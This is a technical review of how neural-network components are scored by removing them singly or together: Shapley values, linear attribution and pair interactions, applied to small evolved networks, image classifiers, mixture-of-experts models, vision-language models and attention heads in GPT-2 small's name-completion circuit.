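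This happens because of how the network is wired. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and it inhibits itself through a connection to itself. Neuron 4, which stands for an action the network often chooses, depends heavily on input −1. Inputs −1 and −4 tend to move in opposite directions, so neuron 0 is most strongly excited just as neuron 4 weakens. Self-inhibition keeps neuron 0 from dominating in the intact network, and without it the cannon does nothing.

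Cutting only the link from input −4 to neuron 0 is harmless, because the self-inhibition then has little to suppress. If the self-loop has already been cut, cutting this link restores the score, because nothing then drives neuron 0 hard enough to win. Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion restores a behaviour that the first abolished. It is also called the Sprague effect, after James Sprague's 1966 work on vision in cats. One theory is that the first lesion frees a competing region from inhibition and the second removes the competitor. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network shows the effect with fixed weights, so it doesn't require regrowth or relearning.

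A toy network with output $1 - (1-a)b$ has the same structure. Let $A$ be the self-loop and $B$ the link from input −4, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the corresponding part is intact and 0 when it is disabled. Disabling $A$ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, while disabling $B$ alone or both parts together leaves it at 1. So $E(A) = 1$, $E(B) = 0$ and $E(AB) = 0$, and the interaction is −1. Single ablation correctly shows that the network needs $A$, but not that it needs $A$ only because of $B$. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that the evolved solution is wasteful, because it adds a loop to cancel a harmful link that could have been removed.

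As a second measure of importance, they calculated how much each single removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The removals that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most. This agreement gave false reassurance about the ranking from single ablation, because both measures came from removing one part while everything else was intact. Neither could show how much a part matters when other parts are also missing.

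### Averaging over every order of removal

To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine removing a network's components one after another, in some order, until none is left. Each component's contribution is the additional damage at the moment of its removal. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders:

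$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[E(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - E(P_i^R)\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of components, $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders, and $P_i^R$ is the set of components removed before $i$ in order $R$. Most papers describe adding parts to an empty network instead. That gives the same values, because every order read backwards is another order.

The values of all the components add up to the damage from removing everything. Interchangeable components get equal values, and a component that never makes a difference gets zero. If the metric is the sum of two other metrics, each component's value is the sum of its values under those two. No other scoring rule has all four properties. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an orchestra. Each string player gets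 a small value because the others can usually cover for a missing player, but the string section's values can add up to a large total. A player who introduces mistakes gets a negative value.

In both toy networks, this averaging gives $A$ and $B$ a value of 1/2 each. In the OR network, removing the first part doesn't affect performance, and removing the second lowers it by 1. In the AND network, removing the first part lowers performance by 1, and removing the second has no further effect. Each part goes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its average is 1/2.

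| Network | E(A) | E(B) | E(AB) | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-loop (A) and harmful link (B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

With two components, the formula reduces to $\phi_A = E(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(A,B)$. In general, the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the components involved. It can therefore find redundant parts that single ablation misses, and it gives the harmful link a negative score. But it cannot distinguish redundancy from joint need, so a researcher who knows only that a component scored 1/2 can't tell whether removing it alone would do nothing or destroy the output.

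Computing exact values requires testing every combination of removals, which means 524,288 sets for 19 neurons and about $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ for 51 connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. Going through one order gives one contribution for each component, and averaging a component's contributions over the sampled orders gives an unbiased estimate of its exact value. In total, they tested around 70,000 combinations of removals and had the network play 16 games with each.

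The new ranking put neuron 0 first and gave neuron −4 a negative value, though single ablation had shown neither to be important. Among the connections, the self-loop scored highest, and the connection from −1 to 4, which drives the competing action, came second. The connection from −4 to 0 had the only large negative value, matching the last row of the table.

This mechanism explains the scores of the two connections better than the score of neuron 0. Removing the neuron always removes both the self-loop and the harmful link, which does no harm when the rest of the network is intact. The neuron's high score must therefore come from cases where other neurons are also missing, which the interaction between the two connections doesn't explain.

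Such cases dominate the Shapley value. A component is equally likely to go at any position in the order, so its effect in the intact network has a weight of only 1/19 in a neuron's score and 1/51 in a connection's. The rest of the score comes from networks that are already damaged, often severely. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the single-ablation results as biased, but it seems fairer to say that the two methods measure different things. Single ablation measures what the working network would lose without a part, while the Shapley value measures what the part adds on average across all damaged versions of the network.

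*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* provides better evidence for the Shapley value. In its simulated strokes, a method based on the Shapley value was one of the two that beat the single-region methods. Some of the simulated functions were built to show the Sprague effect. They depended on two areas that inhibited each other, so performance was normal if both were intact or both were damaged. The methods only had to find the areas involved, which is easier than working out how they interact.

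Fakhar and Hilgetag write that a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. They used the scores to decide where to look, then discovered the role of the self-loop by examining the wiring and recording activity. They recommend using single lesions to test a specific hypothesis, preferably alongside other methods, rather than to map functions onto parts.

### Interactions between pairs, with the opposite sign

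To recover some of the information lost in averaging, Fakhar and Hilgetag also scored pairs of connections. For each pair, they calculated the Shapley value of the two treated as a single component, then subtracted the value that each has when the other is disabled. With only two components, this gives

$$E(AB) - [E(AB) - E(B)] - [E(AB) - E(A)] = E(A) + E(B) - E(AB) = -I(A,B).$$

Their sign convention is therefore the reverse of the one used here. They call a positive result "net-synergy" and a negative one "net-redundancy", so the OR network scores −1 and the AND network +1. In larger networks, they also average the score over different sets of other missing components.

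The self-loop and the harmful link had the strongest net-synergy of all 1,275 pairs. "Synergy" is an odd name here, since the link only does harm and the loop is useful only for containing it. The toy version has a net-synergy of +1, the same as the AND network, so Fakhar and Hilgetag needed a further test to pick out paradoxical effects. They looked for connections that lower the score when a partner is missing but raise it when the partner is intact. They found many, mostly among pairs with positive interactions.

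The number of interactions they found depends on choices that they acknowledge were partly arbitrary. They considered only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. To save computation, they also sampled 100 orders instead of the 1,000 used for single connections, which makes the pair scores less certain. The self-loop and its partner are the best-supported pair because the wiring and activity independently explain the result.

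### From 19 neurons to 17,216 filters

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the same score to Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with 17,216 filters. The paper used mean ablation, with the classifier's accuracy as the metric.

Plain sampling would have taken too long, so they added two shortcuts. First, as they removed filters in a random order, they counted every remaining contribution as zero once the classifier stopped working. Second, they stopped sampling filters whose scores were already clearly above or below the cut-off for the top 100, and continued sampling only the uncertain ones. On a smaller network, each shortcut reduced the work by about a factor of ten. Selective sampling ranked the filters almost exactly as ordinary sampling did, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

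Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their method, which uses Shapley values, with neuron conductance, a score based on gradients, which estimate how the output responds to small changes. Reducing the classifier to chance required removing about twice as many filters when they were chosen by conductance. In a separate search for filters that matter to one class, removing the top ten for "carousel" left accuracy on that class at 20% with Shapley values and 64% with conductance. Shapley values were also better than single ablation at finding class-specific filters in the four classes Ghorbani and Zou showed.

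Ghorbani and Zou used negative scores to repair a network that classified faces by gender but was right on only 54.7% of Black women. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on a set of photographs balanced by gender and race, then disabled the filters with the most negative scores, without retraining the network. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the balanced set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original data fell only slightly.

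Redundant filters may score lower in such a large network than in the two-part example. Suppose removing a random tenth of the filters reduces the classifier to chance. An indispensable filter then adds to its score only when it is among the first tenth removed, which happens in 1 order out of 10. A filter with one exact backup adds to its score only when both are in that first tenth and it is removed after its backup, which happens in 1 order out of 200. If the damage is the same in both cases, the redundant filter scores a twentieth as much. A low Shapley value in a fragile network is therefore weak evidence that a filter is unimportant.

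Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), including Hilgetag and Kording, have since applied the method to a language model in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* They scored the 256 "experts" in Mixtral 8x7B, which are subnetworks arranged eight to a layer across 32 layers. Each layer uses two of its experts for each word or word fragment it processes. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor, even after they had reduced the precision of the model's weights to speed it up.

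They scored the experts on simple arithmetic, then removed some of them and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which it normally solves about 65%. Removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy, while removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced it by 14%. Removing one of the highest-scoring experts reduced it about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The arithmetic scores therefore also indicated which experts mattered for a harder task.

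Dixit and colleagues suggest that many low-scoring experts are redundant, but some may instead be irrelevant to mathematics, and the scores can't be used to tell which. The researchers acknowledge that neurons' individual contributions don't show whether two neurons overlap in function. They recommend analysing pairs, which they left for later work.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

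Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, asked a more practical question: can a simple formula predict what will happen when an arbitrary group of components is disabled? Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one image at a time. It disables a random group of components, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits a linear model to the results:

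$$f(C) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i,$$

where $C$ is the disabled group, $f(C)$ is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class, $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the score of component $i$. The formula predicts that disabling a group lowers the result by the sum of its members' scores.

Shah and colleagues tested it on three image classifiers, setting the weights of the disabled components to zero:

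| Network and data | Components | Share disabled each time | Random groups per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

They then disabled new random groups and compared the results with COAR's predictions. For the ResNet-50, the correlation averaged 0.65. Adding up the effects of single ablations, the best of the four alternatives they tried, gave only 0.34. COAR's predictions remained fairly accurate when the groups were larger than those used for fitting. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the disabled share rose from 10% to 15%.

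Two-component networks help explain the advantage over single ablation. If each component is disabled independently with probability $\alpha$, the fitted score of $A$ is $E(A) + \alpha I(A,B)$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a component of the OR network scores 0.05 and a component of the AND network scores 0.95. In a real network, each component can interact with thousands of others. Disabling 5% of the ResNet-50's filters removes 1,136 at once, so even tiny interactions can add up. COAR measures each filter's effect while many others are disabled, whereas single ablation measures it in an otherwise intact network.

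Averaging $E(A) + \alpha I(A,B)$ over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives $E(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(A,B)$, the Shapley value. The two methods are therefore closely related but differ in how they weight small and large removals. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes another form of this link, due to Lundberg and Lee, in which fitting a linear model to groups of every size yields exactly the Shapley values, provided that very small and very large groups get most of the weight.

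The share of components disabled therefore matters. At 5%, COAR can distinguish the OR network from the AND network, which the Shapley value cannot do, but it gives the OR network's components very low scores. With three interchangeable components, each would score only 0.0025. Disabling a larger share gives redundant components more weight. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method on models that answer questions about pictures, and disables 75% of the heads at a time. In tests of shares from 12.5% to 87.5%, the method worked best above 50%, where it needed fewer heads to achieve the same faithfulness. Faithfulness here means how closely the selected heads reproduce the model's behaviour when all the others are disabled.

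Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula is a poor match for a network with many nonlinear interactions, and they present its accuracy as an empirical finding. A correlation of 0.65 means the formula accounts for roughly 40% of the variation between groups. Some of the rest probably comes from interactions and from error in estimating 22,720 scores from 100,000 trials.

The formula can also fail badly for a particular group even if it predicts random groups well. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it predicts that disabling both components will cause a drop of 0.1 in the OR network and 1.9 in the AND network, when the true drop is 1 in each. Random groups seldom contain both members of a given pair, so errors like these hardly affect the average correlation. Someone who wants to know whether two specific components back each other up would still have to disable both.

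The linear scores worked well for choosing what to remove. Shah and colleagues lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% by disabling eight of its 22,720 filters, without reducing its overall accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on images in which a small blue square often accompanied aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Disabling 25 filters raised accuracy on those images to 84% and changed accuracy on images without the square by no more than one point. In both cases they confirmed the choice of filters by disabling the whole group, so the evidence doesn't depend on the linear scores being exact.

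### What a single number leaves out

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that giving each pair one signed score is not enough to recover what a linear score loses. Their proof uses a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. They replace missing inputs with random bits. The expected squared error is 0 when all three inputs are present and 1/2 when any input is missing, because the output is then no better than a coin toss.

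Some pair scores measure the effect of two inputs without the third, and these are zero because two inputs alone are useless. Others, such as Fakhar and Hilgetag's, average over the third input being present or absent, and these have a size of 1/4. We can't tell from either number that the inputs work only when all three are present.

Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each component. They consider every set of other components that could be present, and record how much adding the component improves the result. Its uniqueness $U$ is the smallest improvement in any of these situations. Its redundancy $R$ is the improvement when nothing else is present, minus $U$. Its synergy $S$ is the largest improvement minus the improvement when nothing else is present. Each component of the three basic toy networks then has a different profile:

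| Network | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This resolves the ambiguity in the Shapley value, but the labels depend on starting from an empty network. If an experimenter started from the intact network and applied the same formulas to the damage from removals, the redundancy and synergy labels would be reversed. The proof also depends on the starting point, because the pair scores in the three-input function are zero only when inputs are added to an empty set. Removing any one input from the intact set raises the error from 0 to 1/2, so single ablation finds all three.

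Aghilar and colleagues also tested ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, using mean ablation to disable them in all 1,024 possible combinations. A head's contribution to the logit difference varied widely depending on which of the other nine were disabled. The contribution of head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9) ranged from −1.214 to 0.192. Head 4.11 contributed −0.020 when tested by itself but as much as 0.441 in another combination, so no single number could summarise either head well.

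The ranges are easier to trust than the labels. For this experiment, Aghilar and colleagues treat the improvement from a head when nothing else is present as the result of an ordinary single-head test. If that test starts from the intact model, a head with backups would be labelled synergistic. They also say that two heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but their averages for heads that copy the answer name are 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. A pair's scores are its strongest synergy and strongest redundancy in any combination, so the same two heads can score on both.

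Aghilar and colleagues limit their proof to functions like the three-input example and don't claim that pair scores always fail. Their alternative also takes a lot of computation, because an exact profile requires testing every combination. With ten heads, each extreme value comes from one of 512 situations, possibly one that the model never approaches in normal use. The other 134 heads stayed intact, so the test could not reveal a backup that appears only when some of them are disabled. For larger sets, Aghilar and colleagues sample combinations, which can miss the situation where a component helps least and so make it look more unique than it is.

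## Attention heads that can be spared singly but not together

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, disabled attention heads in two trained language models by setting their outputs to zero. They found that most heads could be removed one at a time with hardly any loss in performance. One model translates English into French. It has 96 heads that process the English sentence, 96 that process the French generated so far, and 96 that attend from the French to the English, with each set arranged in six layers of 16. The other is BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and which they had trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another.

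Michel and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 heads that read the English changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and four of those removals raised it. No removal changed it by more than 0.53 points. They concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

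They then cut a whole layer down to its single best head, leaving the other layers alone. This did little damage in most layers. BERT lost at most 0.96 percentage points of accuracy, which was not significant, but the translator lost 13.56 BLEU points when they cut the last layer that attends to the English source text this way. In the reviews NeurIPS (2019) published, one reviewer was disappointed that they had picked the best head using the test set and had cut only one layer at a time. The paper's appendix fixes the first problem by choosing the head on separate data. Keeping one head then did significant damage in half of the translator's layers, but in none of BERT's, and the worst loss grew to 18.89 points.

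Cutting one layer at a time was the more serious limitation. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important, the translator could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50 to 60% of its heads. In a blog post also called *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, Michel (2020) wrote that multiple heads are, in general, better than one.

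### Why "any" does not imply "all"

Each test on the translator removed one head and left the other 287 intact, so it cannot show whether the model could do without that head if fifty others were also removed. Interactions between heads can make the joint loss in performance much larger than the single losses, and many losses too small to reach statistical significance can also add up to a large one.

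In the translator, the effects of removing single heads are a poor guide to the effect of removing many at once. The 96 changes from removing the English-reading heads one by one add up to a net 2.6 BLEU points, but removing 80% of those heads together lowered the score to about 30, a loss of roughly six points. The same problem occurs with layers. Most layers can be cut to one head if the other layers keep all of theirs, but Michel and colleagues found that neither model could run with only one head in every layer without retraining or substantial losses.

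Michel and colleagues got better results when they ordered removals by how sensitive the model's loss was to each head, estimated from gradients, than when they ordered them by the effect of removing each head alone. They don't explain the difference, and one reviewer asked about it. Part of the reason may be that the loss, unlike BLEU and accuracy, reflects small shifts in probability. The sensitivity score also averages the size of a head's effect and ignores its direction, so helpful effects on some sentences don't cancel harmful effects on others.

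Newer models also have heads that can be removed together with little effect, though perhaps fewer. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero about 12% of the heads together and keep accuracy within 1% of the original, though the share ranged from about 6% to 21% between models. They chose the heads separately for each question, usually those with the smallest outputs relative to their layer. The 12% is therefore the share of heads that are inactive on a typical question, and permanently removing any fixed set that large might lower accuracy more.

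### When the picture contradicts memory

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) compared single and joint removals on the same inputs in models that take both pictures and text. Lietzow and colleagues showed the models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was and, as a separate question, what colour a strawberry usually is. To answer the second question, a model has to ignore the colour in the picture and rely on what it learned in training. The five models they tested often failed at this, with accuracy between 17.7% and 55.7%. Lietzow and colleagues kept only the images on which a model had answered both questions correctly.

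To find the heads responsible, they ran each image with both questions and copied one head's output from one run into the other, at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They tracked the margin, meaning the logit of the object's usual colour minus the logit of the colour shown. The score for a head is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

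where $\Delta_{\text{source}}$ is the margin in the run that supplies the output, $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ the margin in the run that receives it, and $\Delta_{\text{patched}}$ the margin after the copy. Suppose the margin is 3 when the question is about strawberries in general and −5 when it is about the picture. If copying one head's output from the picture run into the general run lowers the margin from 3 to 1, the head scores $(1-3)/(-5-3) = 0.25$.

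Each head gets two scores, one for each direction of copying. Lietzow and colleagues found the line along which these pairs vary most, and called a head "promoting" if it lay more than two standard deviations out on the positive side. They then zeroed the promoting heads, both individually and all at once. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
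| Images tested | 212 | 121 |
| Promoting heads | 21 of 784 | 8 of 208 |
| Answers flipped by removing the whole group | 145 (68.4%) | 116 (95.9%) |
| Of those, answers that no single removal flips | 124 (85.5%) | 41 (35.3%) |

A flip means that the model now gives the colour in the picture when asked for the usual one. Removing the same groups of heads changed only 2.4% and 0.8% of the answers to the question about the picture, so the models could still see and name colours. Removing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect in Qwen-VL 7B, because the most influential head flipped only 9.4% of the answers. In PaliGemma 3B, the same test would have revealed most of the effect, because head 15.7 alone flipped 60.3% of the answers that the whole group flipped.

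The group of heads may be incomplete, since the copying test that selected it also changed one head at a time. Nearly a third of Qwen-VL 7B's answers survived the loss of all 21 heads. Other heads may support those answers, or the model may not need heads at that position to produce them.

### A threshold and 21 equal contributions

Lietzow and colleagues call an answer "compensated" if removing the group of heads flips it but removing any single head does not. An answer can meet this definition even if no head compensates for a missing one, despite what the word suggests. Suppose a model has 21 heads that each add exactly 0.5 to the margin, regardless of the other heads. The rest of the model adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the image, and the model gives the usual colour as long as the margin is above zero.

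| Image | Rest of the model | Intact margin | One head removed | All 21 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | −10.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −10.2 |
| Banana | −6 | 4.5 | 4 | −6 |
| Elephant | +1 | 11.5 | 11 | 1 |

Removing any one head changes the model's prediction for the strawberry image. The prediction for the banana image changes only after nine heads are removed, and the prediction for the elephant image never changes. Yet the heads behave identically on all three images. Each removal lowers the margin by 0.5, and removing all 21 heads lowers it by 10.5, exactly the sum of the individual effects, so the heads do not interact when measured on the margin. A test that counts only changed predictions would treat the banana image as a case where the remaining heads compensate for the removed ones.

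The real margins moved in much the same way. Lietzow and colleagues report that single removals lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 even where the effect was spread over many heads, which they interpret as a partial contribution from each head. PaliGemma 3B's results also look like the effect of a threshold. Of the 116 answers, 75 can be flipped by removing a single head. Head 15.7 flips 70 of these, so the other seven heads add only five. But the second most influential head flips 44 answers by itself, so most of those must be answers that head 15.7 also flips. This overlap would be expected if some images are close calls, where almost any sizeable drop in the margin changes the answer.

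When heads have backups, removing them together with those backups lowers the margin by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. A threshold can't explain this excess, because it appears in the margin itself. Gong and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where removing a group of heads together with its backups lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the losses from the single removals.

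The margin shifts in the vision-language models fit summation better than full backup, but they don't rule out partial backup. A head whose removal lowers the margin by 0.5 might have been contributing 1.5, with other heads making up the other 1.0 after it was removed. Comparing the margin shift from removing the group with the sum of the single shifts would help to settle this, but Lietzow and colleagues report only flip rates for the group.

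The same doubt applies to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which tested a small language model on recalling a codeword from earlier in a text. Four heads in the model's first layer attended to the codeword. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%. Removing all four lowered it to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from the same layer did not reduce it. The individual losses add up to about 37 points, compared with a joint loss of 69. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* calls this redundancy, but the same accuracy figures could arise if the four heads contribute separately and the model answers correctly only when their combined contribution passes a threshold.

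### What accuracy leaves out

Even removing heads jointly can seem harmless if the experimenter measures only accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed groups of heads from three models with about a billion active parameters each, replacing the heads' outputs with averages. One task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing five heads from OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 99.6%, but cut the logit margin between valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5. Another task was to complete a sentence with the right name. Removing five heads from OLMoE, a model built from many expert subnetworks, reduced the margin on this task from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy almost unchanged. Xu recommends reporting both accuracy and logit margin.

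Accuracy can hide the effect of removing a head when the model's initial score is very high or very low. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a word-copying task, where it scored 99.5%, and an arithmetic task, where it scored 0%. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and a model near 100% can become much less confident before it gets anything wrong. The log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks. On copying, removing any one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, which cut the probability by about a third. Huang chose those heads using half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half.

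Huang also found a programming error that can ruin the test whatever the metric. GPT-2's attention layer mixes the outputs of its 12 heads before passing them on, so code that zeroes one twelfth of the layer's final output removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. An existing program that Huang audited made this error. The effects it measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top fives had no head in common.

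### Differences between models

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the amount of redundancy depends on the architecture. The contrast between Qwen-VL 7B and PaliGemma 3B is large, but these models also differ in size, and size seems to matter at least as much within each family:

| Model | Promoting heads | Flipped by the whole group | Flipped by the most influential head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
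| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In both families with two sizes, the larger model has more promoting heads and depends less on any one of them. The two 7B models differ, so architecture may well matter, but five models are too few to separate its effect from that of size.

Differences in confidence could also produce some of this pattern. In the 21-head example, adding 5 to every margin would stop any single removal from flipping the strawberry answer, even though each head would contribute the same amount as before. The larger Qwen-VL and PaliGemma models are more accurate than the smaller ones when the picture is misleading (55.7% against 17.7% for Qwen-VL and 44.6% against 32.4% for PaliGemma), and their correct answers may also have wider margins. Comparing models by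 how much each head shifts the margin, relative to the intact margin, would be fairer than comparing their flip rates.

Models can also rely on different kinds of heads for the same task. In Xu's name-completion test, the most damaging group to remove from Pythia 1B was the heads that attend to the previous word, which cost 82 points of accuracy. Removing the corresponding group from OLMo 1B improved accuracy by 6 points. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the wrong name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the right name. In Pythia, removing both of these last two groups lowered accuracy by more than their separate effects combined. Removing the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33, but removing both lowered it by 53 and moved the average margin from 4.00 to −0.47, in favour of the wrong name.

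Even two copies of one architecture can differ in which heads they depend on. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained its small model six times from different random starting points. In one copy, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers barely affected codeword recall at the checkpoint where the four first-layer heads were tested. In another, removing four heads from those layers cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, and removing the four first-layer heads instead cut it to 25.1%.

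## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and worked out what each group of heads does. This circuit has become the most common benchmark for methods that locate capabilities. Several research teams have since removed the same heads in different ways, and their results show what ablating a single component misses and why.

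### How the circuit works

Every prompt mentions two names and then repeats one of them, and the right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all prompts.

"Interpretability in the Wild" disables a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over prompts that have the same template but three unrelated names, such as "Anna and Tom went to the store; Paul gave a drink to". The average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about which names appeared or which one appeared twice.

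They found the heads by working backwards from the answer. Their technique, path patching, replaces a head's output only on its direct route to a chosen destination and holds all other heads at their normal outputs. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that directly affect those heads, and so on. The result was seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
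| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send a similar signal, using the marks from the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
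| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Support the answer when the name movers are disabled |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. Wang and colleagues tested most of these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also changed the signal from the S-inhibition heads to mark Mary as the repeated name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16 because the name movers now copied "John".

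The account also predicts that repeating both names will confuse the model. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut the logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23% of prompts. Adding a sentence about John instead left the difference at 3.64, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

### Heads that appear after a removal

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer. They then repeated path patching in the ablated model. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. Of the two negative heads, one now lowered the logit difference by less than before, and the other, 10.7, raised it.

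With the name movers ablated, eight heads outside the other groups had a direct effect above 2%. "Interpretability in the Wild" calls these the backup name movers and acknowledges that the threshold was arbitrary. The original search missed them because it altered one head at a time and left the name movers working. In the intact model, four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John".

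The MLP layers, which contain the neurons outside the attention heads, showed the same pattern. The model still performed well after the loss of any single MLP layer other than the first. Disabling all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

The backups also show a weakness in faithfulness, the usual measure of how good a circuit is. With everything else disabled, the 26 heads fell short of the full model's logit difference by 0.46. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups and the negative heads, fell short by only 0.1 and so scores better on faithfulness.

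Wang and colleagues proposed a second criterion, completeness, to catch such omissions. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $C$ work, and let $N$ be the whole network. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(N \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, the circuit should respond to damage in the same way as the model. The smaller circuit fails when $K$ is the name movers, because the model has backups and the circuit doesn't. The 26-head circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or a whole group, but a greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say from them what the circuit lacks.

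### Joint and summed effects

Gong and colleagues measured how much removing one head at a time understates the importance of the name movers and backups. They disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero, on prompts where the intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57.

| Heads disabled | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
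| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

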